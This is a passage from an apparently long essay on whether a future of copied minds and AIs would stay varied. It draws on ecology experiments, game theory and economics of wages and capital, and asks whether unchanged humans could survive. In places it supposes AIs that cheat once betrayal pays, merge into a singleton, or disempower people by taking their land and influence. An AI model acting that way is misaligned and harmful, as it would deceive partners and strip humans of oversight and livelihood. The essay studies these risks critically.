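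Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that communication takes effort even when aims are shared. In his experience of large companies, the problem was less that he disagreed with the plan than that it was too big and complicated to understand. Wei Dai answered that each division could run like a separate company, under a chief executive who intervened only when coordination was worth the trouble. Shah then pointed out that if each division became a monopoly, the company would have no rivals to compare a division with and nothing to replace it with if it did badly. He guessed that this disadvantage was small, and ended up more convinced that conflicting aims are the larger problem.

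Dai thinks AI organisations could grow larger than upload organisations because AIs could specialise without their values diverging. One copy of an AI could learn law and another engineering while both kept the same values. This depends on a mind's values being separate from the rest of it, like a small file that every copy can carry unchanged. Hanson doubts that large minds work this way. He thinks parts that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values, which would be hard to detect and correct. If Dai is right, members of an organisation could have the same values but very different skills.

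### What uniformity costs

Minds assembled from standard modules might come in trillions of combinations, yet a flaw in one popular memory module would affect everyone who used it. The American maize crop had a similar problem in 1970, when a fungus destroyed about 15% of it. Farmers were growing many different hybrids, but roughly four-fifths of the crop shared one inherited component that made the plants vulnerable to the fungus. Seed companies liked this component because it saved them from removing the tassels by hand.

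Copies of a whole mind share all their weaknesses at first. Hanson expects uploads to fear "mind theft" more than the end of any one copy, and to suspect that unusual experiences are simulations designed to test their loyalty or extract their secrets. They would have good reason to, because a thief with one stolen copy could put it through thousands of staged conversations, restarting it after each failure, until he found a lie that worked. He could then tell the same lie to every other copy. Merged minds would have a different weakness. Sotala and Valpola warn that an enemy might build a flawed mind and send it to join them.

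Copies also make poor advisers to one another. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A million identical copies who see the same evidence will all give the same answer, so their majority will be right only 60% of the time. Averaging estimates has the same problem. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is *r*, the average of *N* copies is only as accurate as the average of *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent judges. With a correlation of one half, the average of a million copies is slightly less accurate than the average of two independent judges. Giving the copies different training and evidence would help, but it would also make them less alike.

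An organisation that owned every copy of a mind would bear the whole loss from a shared mistake, so it would have a reason to keep some different minds. Separate buyers have a much weaker reason. A farmer who gave up the standard maize in 1969 would have done almost nothing to prevent an epidemic, though his own field might have survived it. Markets can therefore produce more uniformity than anyone would choose for the world as a whole. Buyers do get some protection from choosing a rare mind, since a thief gains most by studying the most common one.

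### How far each pressure reaches

Copying the best worker can reduce the number of designs worldwide, because employers in every country can buy copies of the same one. Standard parts can spread in the same way, and a standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The main limit is that jobs differ. Hanson's scenario has a few hundred clans of copied workers partly because no one person is the best lawyer, the best engineer and the best comedian. An AI that could learn any of these jobs equally well might do them all, so far fewer AI designs could be in wide use.

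Superorganisms, merged minds and Dai's giant companies mainly make the members of each group alike. If 50 states each ran entirely on copies of one mind, the world could still have 50 designs, unless some states had bought the same one. After that, the number would fall only if some states absorbed others or left them far behind. Shulman thinks this could happen quickly, since a state whose economy doubled in weeks could turn a lead in productivity into a military lead before its rivals caught up. Dai expects countries that refuse to centralise to fall behind in resources and bargaining power, even without a war.

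Shah questioned whether countries compete in this way, since one with a less efficient economy does not vanish. Dai agreed that such a country would survive if there were no military conflict, but thought it would have little influence on how the universe turned out. He also recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future, as he was doing himself.

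## When competition preserves variety

Among living things, the best competitor often loses its advantage as it becomes common. Most arguments that minds will converge on a single design depend on the best design staying the best however common it becomes. Species compete without any agreement to hold back, yet there are millions of them. Ecologists have spent nearly a century working out when competition leaves one winner or many. Much of their reasoning requires only populations that grow and limit each other's growth, so it also applies to minds that copy themselves.

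### One resource, one survivor

In the 1930s the biologist G. F. Gause grew competing species of yeast, and of the single-celled organism *Paramecium*, in the laboratory. He used the results to develop a hypothesis of competitive dominance (Simha et al., 2022). It became the principle of competitive exclusion, which holds that two types living on one resource in the same way cannot both last. One will be at least slightly better at growing when the resource is scarce, and it will keep growing until too little is left for the other to replace its losses.

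The best-known counterexample to the competitive exclusion principle is phytoplankton, drifting algae that live on light, carbon dioxide and a short list of dissolved nutrients. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, pointed out that these nutrients are so scarce in summer that competition must be severe, and that turbulent open water offers few separate places to live. The principle predicts that only one species will survive under these conditions, but even a small volume of lake water contains many.

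Hutchinson kept the principle anyway. It follows mathematically from a few simple assumptions, so when its prediction fails, at least one assumption must be false, and biologists can look for it. He mainly suspected the assumption that conditions stay the same for long enough. If the seasons change about as fast as one alga can replace another, the leading species loses its advantage before it has eliminated the others. If replacement is much faster, exclusion is complete before the seasons change. If it is much slower, the competitors live through many cycles, and the one best suited to the full cycle wins.

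Hutchinson considered other explanations too. An efficient alga that needs a vitamin cannot eliminate a less efficient one that leaks it into the water. A predator that holds back one competitor may leave room for another. He doubted that such relationships could account for tens of species living together. But he also saw a problem with the explanation based on constant change. Such change should occasionally drive species extinct by chance, yet the mud of one pond showed the same few algae living together for very long periods.

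His point about timing makes it hard to guess what fast minds would do. A population that doubles in days could drive out its competitors before a human government noticed. But these minds would also invent things and change prices just as quickly, so the conditions that favour one kind might not last long either. Fast copying therefore favours exclusion only if the minds' surroundings change more slowly than their numbers.

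### Growing when rare

A kind of being lasts if its numbers recover whenever it becomes scarce. Chesson uses this test for stable coexistence in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000). Ecologists measure this with the invasion growth rate, which *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (2025) defines as a rare type's average growth per individual while the rest of the community is at a steady state. If two types each have a positive rate when the other is established, neither can push the other out.

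The condition for this takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that types A and B grow at rates *a* and *b* when there is plenty of everything. Each unit of a type's own population lowers its growth rate by 1, and each unit of the other type lowers it by ρ (rho), which measures how far the two overlap in what they use. Left alone, A grows until its population reaches *a*, where its growth rate is zero. A few Bs arriving at that point grow at *b* − ρ*a*, which is positive only if *b*/*a* is greater than ρ. In the opposite case, a few As among established Bs grow only if *b*/*a* is less than 1/ρ. If κ (kappa) stands for the fitness ratio *b*/*a*, both types last when

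ρ < κ < 1/ρ

When the two types affect each other unequally, the definitions of ρ and κ become more complicated, but the condition has the same form. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* starts from the more general equations.

At an overlap of 0.5, the weaker type, A, survives if the stronger type, B, grows less than twice as fast, and disappears otherwise. Even when A survives, it may be rare. If B grows 1.5 times as fast as A, A settles at 20% of the population. If B grows 1.9 times as fast, A settles at about 3.4%, and the effective number of kinds is only 1.07.

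A type with a thousandfold disadvantage can survive only if the overlap is below 0.001. At an overlap of 0.0005, the slower type would be half as numerous as it would be alone, and would make up one in 2,000 of the total. Very unequal types can therefore coexist if they use almost none of the same resources, but that is hard when all of them need energy, matter and space.

When the overlap is complete (ρ = 1), the permitted range shrinks to nothing, and making the competitors more equal only slows the exclusion. Chesson calls a mechanism equalising if it narrows the average gap between types, and stabilising if it makes a type hinder itself more than it hinders others. Only stabilising mechanisms are essential for coexistence. For example, a fixed subsidy to the slower of two groups of minds would be equalising, while a tax on each group that rose with its share of the population would be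 stabilising.

The condition describes competition between neighbours, which does not by itself determine whether a species survives across a whole landscape. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* applies the condition to two small meadow plants, the native *Plectritis congesta* and the introduced *Valerianella locusta*. In a controlled experiment, *Plectritis* could invade established stands of *Valerianella* in both wet and dry soil. Yet both plants occur in the same remnants of oak savanna, so the local advantage of *Plectritis* has not eliminated *Valerianella* from the region.

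Selection is frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common it is. If rarity helps, selection protects variety because each type recovers as it becomes scarce. Biologists usually assume in laboratory experiments that a mutation's advantage stays constant, but *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) disputes this. If rarity is a handicap, as it is for a module that few others can work with, selection tends to eliminate rare types. Future minds would face both pressures. An unusual design could lose customers but be somewhat safer from thieves.

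### Bacteria in tubes, on plates and in flasks

Bacteria go through many generations in a week, so biologists can watch variety appear or vanish. In *Adaptive radiation in a heterogeneous environment*, Rainey and Travisano (1998) started with a single type of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in tubes of broth. In tubes left standing, new types evolved in a predictable sequence. The smooth ancestor lived in the broth, a "wrinkly spreader" formed a floating mat at the surface, and a "fuzzy spreader" seemed to live at the bottom, where there is little oxygen. Competition between these specialists maintained all three types.

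Shaking the tubes mixed the air and food evenly and removed the separate places to live. Populations that had already diversified lost their variety, and uniform ones stayed uniform. According to a later correction reported in *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations*, the fuzzy type builds rafts at the surface, which collapse to the bottom and form again. This changes where the fuzzy type lives but not the effect of shaking. Unshaken conditions don't guarantee variety, though. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that only 10% of 1,000 yeast populations in one experiment split into two lasting groups, one attached to the container wall and one at the bottom.

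Variety can also last because no type beats all the others. *Spatial structure* (2026), a review of research on microbes, describes a loop among three strains of *E. coli*, which Kerr and colleagues tested in 2002. One strain makes a toxin and is immune to it, but making the toxin slows its growth. A second is sensitive to the toxin and grows fastest. The third is resistant because of changes in its outer membrane, which also make it worse at taking in food. The toxin makers kill the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the toxin makers, as in rock-paper-scissors.

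Kerr and colleagues grew the three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations. Every day they pressed each plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which preserved the arrangement of the patches. All three strains remained abundant, although no two of them could have shared a plate indefinitely, since one strain in every pair outcompetes the other. Photographs showed patches displacing one another across the plate.

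In shaken flasks only the resistant strain remained. The same thing happened on plates where the experimenters pressed the bacteria onto the velvet several times at different angles. Their computer simulations suggest that once the toxin makers are everywhere, they wipe out the sensitive strain, leaving no strain that can outcompete the resistant one. The survivor was hardly the best competitor in general, since it grew only about 59% as fast as the sensitive strain in liquid. The balance on the still plates might not have lasted indefinitely either. Kerr and colleagues stopped after a week because new resistant mutants were appearing among the sensitive bacteria, and in their simulations variety collapses if resistance is too great or too small a handicap.

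Software minds on a fast network look more like the shaken flask, because an attack or a better copy can reach all of them at once. Borders, incompatible hardware or distance could keep some of them apart.

But even a well-mixed population can split into lineages that coexist. In the experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, researchers keep 12 populations of *E. coli* in flasks, and every morning they move about 1% of each into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. They noticed by accident that bacteria from one population formed colonies of two sizes, although biologists had expected a single winner in each flask because the bacteria were thoroughly mixed and had only one food. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* explains how the two lineages coexist. The large-colony type, L, grows faster while there is glucose. The small-colony type, S,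 survives better after the glucose has run out and feeds on acetate, which L releases as waste when it grows fast.

*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that the two ecotypes coexisted for more than 14,000 generations. Both kept evolving throughout, and no superior third strain arose to replace them. It is less certain how common such pairs are. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape* reports that nine of the 12 populations evolved two lineages that lasted for tens of thousands of generations, while *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* says only that lineages coexisted for over 10,000 generations in some populations.

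*Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential* reports a direct test in which researchers mixed S and L so that each in turn made up about 1% or 99% of the population. Each type generally did better when it was rare. The researchers also found that S, grown without L, could give rise to a third type with big colonies, which generally could not invade when S and L were both present. Mutation kept producing new types, but the flask had only about two niches.

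### Whether competition also produced kindness

Ecological variety is only a modest comfort if every form of life is ruthless. In a talk at the San Diego workshop in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge made the bolder claim that competition doesn't destroy everything of value. He was answering a fear, associated with the blogger Scott Alexander, that AIs multiplying up to the limit of their resources would lose every value except growth and end up identical. Plankton and bacteria already live under such conditions, Millidge said, yet they are enormously varied, and the same kind of competition produced human beings, including our capacity for love. He reasons that any theory predicting the loss of everything of value must therefore contain a mistake.

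Millidge's explanation for the variety is close to the ecologists'. Putting more energy into any one ability brings diminishing returns, and an organism with limited energy can't be good at everything, so organisms benefit from specialising. Each new species also creates openings for others. When one species does very well, the rest come under pressure to evolve ways of countering it. Millidge compares this to weaker parties forming a coalition against whoever is taking over.

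Millidge explains kindness in a similar way. A group whose members help each other can defeat individuals who fight alone, so selection favours affection and friendship. It also favours anger, which leads us to punish cheats, and envy, which makes us resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Curiosity and play make animals explore. Societies then turn these drives into ideas such as duty and justice, which they can teach. Millidge denies that these traits come from spare resources. He thinks that when competition relaxes, creatures mostly drift at random into things that we wouldn't value either.

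Cooperation of this sort depends on conditions. Two of them are repeated dealings and a memory for past conduct, which together can make honesty more rewarding than cheating. Suppose that two minds trade. If both are honest, each gains 3 points from a deal, and if both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. A mind that has been cheated once cheats in every later deal. If there is a 60% chance after each deal that there will be another, honesty earns an average total of 7.5 points and cheating only 6.5. If the chance falls to 40%, honesty earns 5 and cheating about 5.7.

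Power matters for the same reason. If the cheat is strong enough to force the victim to keep trading honestly, it gains 5 every time, for an expected total of 12.5 when the chance of another deal is 60%. Millidge therefore requires that many agents have roughly equal power. They must also have something to gain from trade, be able to communicate, and be unable to compute everything. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because it is too difficult to work out when theft would benefit them. An agent that could always work this out would not need the rule.

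Millidge isn't confident that AIs would meet these conditions. Some might become far more powerful than others, or have enough computing power to calculate the best moment for every betrayal. They might read each other's thoughts so well that cheating became impossible, which would be a kind of utopia but would leave many human virtues without a use. They might also merge. He compares this to single cells joining into animals, which allowed extreme specialisation, since a liver cell only has to be part of a liver. The result could be great variety inside a few enormous minds and very little between them. He thinks it quite possible that all of them would eventually join a singleton, a single power with the final say over everything, and never leave.

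### What his critics dispute

People who replied to the talk online mostly accepted that competing AIs might cooperate. Their main objection was that cooperation as a tactic is not friendship. In the game above, a tactician deals honestly when the chance of another deal is 60% and cheats when it falls to 40%, while a friend would still deal honestly at 40%. People hope that caring about someone for that person's own sake will survive, but an agent could get all the benefits of trade without caring in this way.

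One critic also doubted that limits on computing power would preserve kindness. As a child he had a habit of asking his parents to drive him places, and he dropped it as soon as it stopped being useful. Everyone revises thousands of such habits with ordinary human intelligence. An AI that avoids theft only because theft usually fails could drop that habit once it was intelligent enough to notice the exceptions. A capable planner could likewise imitate curiosity and play whenever they were useful. Human affection is more durable because evolution made us want it for itself, and the argument doesn't show that competition among planners would do that again.

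Others thought Millidge underrated chance. One commenter suggested that evolution might have got early humans to raise children and hunt together through instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Also, unlike our ancestors, an AI that acquires more chips can fill them with copies of itself, so it has less need to win over strangers.

Cooperation may also exclude some beings. Humans cooperate best with beings of similar power, and our treatment of other animals is a discouraging precedent for anyone weaker than the AIs. Companies also have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of companies with no people in them would be dead.

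Millidge conceded in reply that although competition can produce goodness, and did so in our case, it doesn't do so systematically, and that cooperation among AIs might neither include humans nor involve values we would call good. The weaker claim that competition can produce goodness is hard to deny, and it refutes the view that competition must destroy all value. But it offers little reassurance about the future, because we are a small part of what competition has produced, which also includes parasites such as tapeworms.

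### Variety among power-maximisers

Carlsmith considers whether a world of power-maximisers would be uniform or varied. It might settle on a single optimised strategy and repeat it everywhere, and he suspects that such repetition explains a good part of our horror at a universe full of paperclips. Or it might be varied, like an ecosystem, with strategies that keep changing as rivals adapt to them.

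He doubts that competitiveness is a single scale with a best strategy at the top. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land, and there may be loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kerr's bacteria form such a loop, but it exists because cells have drawbacks they cannot avoid. A resistant bacterium has to live with its damaged membrane, just as a shark cannot change its body when it reaches land. A software mind might be able to switch strategies as its opponents changed. If it could do so easily, one kind of mind could use all three strategies in turn, and the loop would no longer keep three kinds alive. Whether a world of power-maximisers would be diverse therefore depends a great deal on whether minds still face trade-offs that they can't escape by rewriting themselves. Some trade-offs seem likely to remain, since running faster takes more resources and a chip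 built for one task is usually worse at others.

Even a teeming world like this would have converged in values, because everyone in it would want power. Its inhabitants would differ in form and way of life. Carlsmith suggests that we might feel about it as we do about nature, which some people love and others find appalling.

Variety also does not protect any particular kind of life. In Lenski's flasks, two ways of living have lasted for thousands of generations, but the bacteria that live in these ways have kept changing, and the strain they came from survives only in freezers. A future ecosystem could likewise contain thousands of kinds of mind, none of which has a sense of humour or cares what happens to its neighbours. To last there without help, a form of life that we value would have to increase whenever it became rare, and our valuing it does not make that happen.

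## Whether unchanged humans could keep a place

Unchanged humans are the hardest case for coexistence. They can't copy themselves, speed up or stop needing food. Under ordinary competition, a kind of life lasts only if it tends to recover when it becomes rare, and people would have no such tendency if software minds wanted the same land and energy. To survive, they would need a protector or an income that rivals can't take away.

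### What a human worker could earn

The usual reassurance is comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in the work for which it gives up the least other output. Suppose that in an hour an AI can draw 1,000 designs or pick 100 baskets of fruit, while a person can manage one design or one basket. The AI gives up ten designs for every basket it picks, while the person gives up only one. If she picks fruit and sells each basket for between one and ten designs, both sides gain. Some task like this nearly always exists, so she can nearly always earn something.

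If there are plenty of AIs, they will pick fruit as well as draw, and a basket will sell for ten designs, the number an AI gives up to pick one. She therefore earns ten times as many designs as she could draw herself in the same time. But Ricardo's principle doesn't guarantee that her wage will pay for food and rent. If an hour's food and rent cost 20 designs because AIs want the same land, she will starve even though she still has a comparative advantage. Horses kept their comparative advantage too. A horse could still pull a cart in 1960, but the work no longer paid for its oats, and the number of horses and mules in the United States had fallen from over 20 million in 1915 to about three million.

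Restrepo, an economist at Yale, derives the wage for a whole economy in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough processing, and that the supply of processing keeps growing. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing food and energy, which have to expand if growth is to continue, and supplementary work, such as live performance, which doesn't. In the long run, computers do all the bottleneck work, sometimes with people alongside. A worker then earns the value of the computing needed to replace her, just as the fruit picker earns the value of the 36 seconds of AI time that her basket saves. Supplementary work that isn't automated pays less than that, since firms would automate it if it paid more.

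Wages therefore stop rising while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and up to 10^54 for all the computers of the far future. With computing at that upper estimate, ten billion people would earn at most about one part in 10^26 of total income. By the same crude measure, this seems some way off. He puts today's computers at about 10^21, so all living brains together still have between 80,000 and eight million times their capacity. If computing doubled every year, it would match the brains' capacity in 16 to 23 years.

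Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrial countries they examined. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. In their model, though, wages fall if automation pushes the share below that level, so they would not keep rising as the share approached zero.

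Restrepo makes a more general argument that total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were before it. Suppose one worker in a hundred moved to a zone without AI and carried on as before. Together, these workers would produce a hundredth of what all workers earned in the old economy. A competitive economy already arranges work so that no such move would raise output, so they must be earning at least that much where they are.

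The proof assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. People in the zone would also want farmland, and the AI economy might outbid them for it. Restrepo answers that AI would help to supply more land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and rents added together would still rise. But that total could rise because landowners collect more rent while wages fall, which would leave tenants worse off.

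Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo. His comparison starts from an economy without any automation, while real workers start from one that has already automated a good deal. They also cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Even in Restrepo's account, if software is what holds automation back, people with the last skill that computers lack may earn a large premium for years and then lose it all at once.

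People could keep some kinds of work for longer. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), seeing, balancing and grasping may take far more computing than mathematics does, although people find them easier. While computing is scarce, people might keep doing essential physical jobs, and labour might keep a positive share of income. This would last permanently only if the supply of computing stopped growing or some physical task could not be automated.

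People might keep other jobs because customers want a human to do them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is much of what spectators pay for. Restrepo expects hospitality and live entertainment to be among the jobs that remain. But this depends on customers caring whether a waiter or a priest is human, and software minds may not. Human customers would also need an income, and in an automated economy most income comes from property.

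### Influence without work

Carlsmith thinks human labour will eventually be uncompetitive at almost everything, and that people who rest their hopes on human priests and poets aren't facing up to this. He still leaves room for human influence, because he separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about, though the three normally go together. For example, parents who can't fight can hire a security guard to watch over their sleeping children. The guard supplies the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what they value.

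In the same way, a person might have an AI assistant that earns money, defends her and brings back resources to use as she likes. If the assistant were as capable as any rival, it could compete on behalf of her values even though her own labour was no longer competitive. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts many of its details, but it shows why people would not automatically lose their influence if human work ended.

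Human values might go on directing much activity through machines or uploads after the last unchanged human had died. Unchanged humans might also survive without directing anything, as the sleeping children do, because somebody else values them. Protecting human values does not necessarily protect human bodies, so people who want both have to secure them separately.

### What people cost

A civilisation that used the Sun's whole output would need very little of it to keep people alive. Ten billion people using ten kilowatts each, roughly what an American uses today, would need 10^14 watts. The Sun produces about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so they would need about three parts in 10^13 of its output. Leaving the whole Earth to them would use less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, though nobody else could then mine the planet or build on it.

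These fractions are tiny only after industry has spread through the solar system. Before then, people and machines would compete for the surface of one planet, which people use very inefficiently. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Averaged over day and night, a plot that size receives about 400 kilowatts of sunlight, from which solar panels could generate about 80. If software minds ran on the 20 watts that a brain uses, the field that feeds one person could power 4,000 of them. Present hardware needs far more power than that to imitate a brain, and panels and computers cost money to build, but a human farmer paying market rent would still be bidding against a great many others for her land.

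Rivals would give up the most by leaving people alone in the early period, when they have the fewest alternatives to people's land. If people still held their land after that period, rivals would come to give up almost nothing by leaving them alone.

### Living on property

Until now, accumulating capital, meaning everything productive except labour, has tended to raise wages, because extra hammers are worth little without workers to use them. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that this effect will end once robots can do the workers' jobs. Capital's share of income, which has ranged between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would then rise towards 100%.

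What a person owned at the transition would therefore matter a great deal. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. Property, usually a home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. The American coefficient is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. The highest national figure on record for income is South Africa's 0.63, in 2014. Trammell and Patel think a coefficient of 0.95 would be possible if all income came from capital, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. In practice the rich save more and have access to better investments, so the gap would keep growing.

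Most of their essay concerns shares of the total, but an unchanged human can live well on a tiny share. Whether she does depends on how much she owns while returns are high. Suppose living costs £20,000 a year and investments briefly return 100%. A family with £20,000 can live on its income but has nothing left to reinvest. A family with £40,000 can spend the same amount and reinvest the rest, and after ten years it will have about £20.5 million. If growth then slows and returns fall to 0.1%, the second family will receive £20,500 a year, which it can live on indefinitely, while the first will receive £20. A family that started with nothing would never have had an income. This assumes that prices stay the same. Rising land prices would make it harder for everyone without land to live on their income.

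A person with enough property would also have to keep it. Bostrom's three reasons for doubting that markets would protect his eudaemonic agents also apply to unchanged humans, though not with the same force. The first is theft, which could be a coup, a long series of small raids, or laws that stronger agents persuade governments to pass in their favour. Weaker agents can steal too, but he expects resources to flow mostly towards the more productive side. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports a related objection to Trammell and Patel from the analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it contradictory to imagine AIs that can do everything living under stable human property law. The two are compatible if the AIs want what their owners want and so uphold their owners' rights, but the safety of the property would still depend on those AIs.

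His second reason is that values drift. For unchanged humans, the danger is more that their children will choose enhancement or uploading than that they will forget what they care about. A single careless generation could also ruin a family because, as Trammell and Patel point out, heirs who spent their capital could never earn it back by working. They expect families to put wealth in trusts that descendants can't quickly spend.

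The third reason is the free-rider problem among well-wishers, which is serious if the aim is to fill much of the universe with flourishing minds. It is much less serious when the aim is only to support unchanged humans, because that costs so little that one rich enthusiast could pay for all of them.

### When governments no longer need people

Laws might change to people's disadvantage without anyone stealing from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small steps, without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Governments currently need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, firms need workers and customers, and songs and ideas depend on people to create and share them. This dependence gives people influence even where they have no formal power, because they can strike, refuse to fight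 or take their money elsewhere.

Each time an AI replaces a person in one of these roles, ignoring people becomes a little easier. A state that gets its revenue from taxing data centres has less need to look after its citizens, and one that has to compete with other states may cut what it spends on its citizens' comfort. Losses in one area also make losses elsewhere more likely. Firms that no longer need human workers can lobby for laws that suit automated firms, and those laws make it easier to do without workers. No one has to intend this result. Oil-rich countries give some idea of how this could go, since several of their governments rely little on taxing citizens and give them little say. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil.

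*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism is fair. A halt partway would leave people with whatever bargaining power they still had, though it would not by itself restore what they had lost.

Trammell and Patel accept that a state with a robot army could suppress a revolt without any popular support, but they don't think democracy has to become irrelevant when labour does. People may have power because production needs them or because they can cause destruction, and technology may spread the ability to cause destruction more widely. When jobs stopped keeping people fit, people started going to the gym, and Trammell and Patel suggest they might similarly find deliberate ways to maintain the political power that work used to give them. The comparison understates the difficulty, because citizens who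 had lost their power, unlike people who had stopped exercising, would need the consent of whoever had gained it to get it back. Rulers would also have a reason to disarm a population that was dangerous enough to be worth listening to.

### Unequal neighbours

One optimistic argument draws on biology. When creatures with different aims and very different strengths live near one another, the stronger seldom wipes out the weaker. Sometimes both benefit. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves seem to catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. Sometimes they avoid each other, as swimmers avoid jellyfish. Most often the stronger ignores the weaker, as people ignore plankton. Greater intelligence would make extermination easier, but it would also make avoidance and trade easier, so optimists see no reason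 to expect extermination to become more common. They add that the main reason people don't hire ants to inspect pipes is that people can't explain the job to ants, whereas AIs could explain jobs to us.

Counting present relationships between species makes the strong seem less harmful than they are, because the count leaves out the species they have already destroyed. The moa, a giant flightless bird, died out within about two centuries of people reaching New Zealand. Indifference from a stronger species is safe only for creatures whose living space nobody else wants. Plankton have done fairly well under human indifference, but orangutans have not, because people want the land under their forests. Unchanged humans live on land that machines could use, so they are in the orangutans' position. Mutual benefit lasts only until the stronger side finds a cheaper supplier, as people did when they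 replaced horses with engines.

A better hope is that some posthumans would care about people for their own sake. Uploads would remember being human and might have human grandchildren, and engineers might succeed in building AIs that are fond of us. Only a few would need to be generous. If sympathetic minds controlled a thousandth of the Sun's output, supporting ten billion people would take less than a billionth of their energy, though defending them in a war could take far more.

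Bostrom suggests one way weak agents might obtain a defender. Advanced minds might be able to inspect each other's motives and commit permanently to an alliance. If a general war for resources threatened, competing coalitions would bargain for support, and some weaker agents might join the eventual winners on irrevocable terms that secured their place. Unchanged humans would be in a weak position to bargain, because they would have little to offer in a war and could not rewrite themselves to guarantee their loyalty. They would do best to bargain early, while others still needed them.

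Nobody has been able to test whether goodwill would survive such a gap in power. People with much better weapons have often treated other people badly, and people treat other animals inconsistently, spending large sums to protect pandas while killing more than 70 billion chickens a year. An upload would have the same human temperament, which did not evolve for such power, so one that made itself a thousand times more capable might be as dangerous as a badly designed AI. Even kind protectors might control people's lives in ways that people would resent, much as owners feed their cats well but decide whether they have kittens.

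### The Amish, the Hutterites and the foragers

The Amish, Sandberg's example, are the most encouraging precedent. Their population in North America has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 now, or roughly 3.5% a year. Families commonly have six or seven children, and most estimates put the share who join the church as adults between 80% and 90%. If couples have six children and 85% of them stay, each generation is about 2.5 times as large as the last, and growth would stop only if retention fell to a third. The Hutterites, who farm in colonies and own their property in common, grew even faster. A few hundred settled in Dakota in the 1870s, and by 1950 there were about 8,500. At the nine children per woman that Bostrom reports, their numbers would have risen even if three-quarters of the children had left. Their families have since become smaller, and they now number around 50,000.

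The Amish and the Hutterites gave up many of the advantages of the society around them and still flourished, with some help from that society. American law excuses the Amish from paying into Social Security, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed them to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Hutterites' history shows how much such groups depend on their neighbours' tolerance. In 1918 two young Hutterite men died after ill-treatment in American military prisons, where they were held for refusing to serve, and most of the colonies moved to Canada. Alberta then restricted where they could buy land from the 1940s until 1973. The Hutterites kept growing throughout, but it mattered that they had been able to move to another country.

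Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how farming displaced foragers. Farmers could get more food from the same land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change if anyone had been able to choose. By common estimates, farming can support 10 to 100 times as many people as foraging on the same land. Farming spread across Europe at an average of about a kilometre a year, slowly enough that many foragers could have lived out their lives without seeing the frontier move far. Nearly everyone foraged for a living twelve thousand years ago, but far fewer than one person in a hundred does today.

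In both records the faster-growing group gained ground. The Amish are a small minority, but they multiply several times faster than other Americans, so their history is poor evidence about what happens to a slow-growing people among fast-growing neighbours. Even the Hutterites would grow slowly compared with minds that can copy themselves. The Amish can also earn a living, because an Amish carpenter competes with carpenters who have similar physical abilities, and they can use their earnings to buy land at the market price. An unchanged human competing with machines would have neither advantage, and the gap between 4,000 software minds and one farmer on the same field is much wider than the gap between farmers and foragers.

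The treatment of the weaker group also depended on its neighbours. A government stronger than the Amish or their neighbours enforces Amish title to their farms, whereas no authority stood over both foragers and farmers. Americans are also rich and have small families, so they barely miss the good farmland they leave to the Amish. Early farmers lived close to hunger, had children to feed, and could save themselves by taking the next valley. Posthumans with plenty to spare could, like the Americans, leave land to unchanged humans. But if they had copied themselves until they were living at subsistence, even the well-meaning ones might need that land, as the early farmers did.

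A few foragers do survive beside a far stronger society. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, probably number no more than a few hundred, and they drive off visitors with arrows. India, with 1.4 billion people, claims the island and could easily take it by force, but it has very little use for the land and forbids anyone to go near.

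## What expansion into space does to variety

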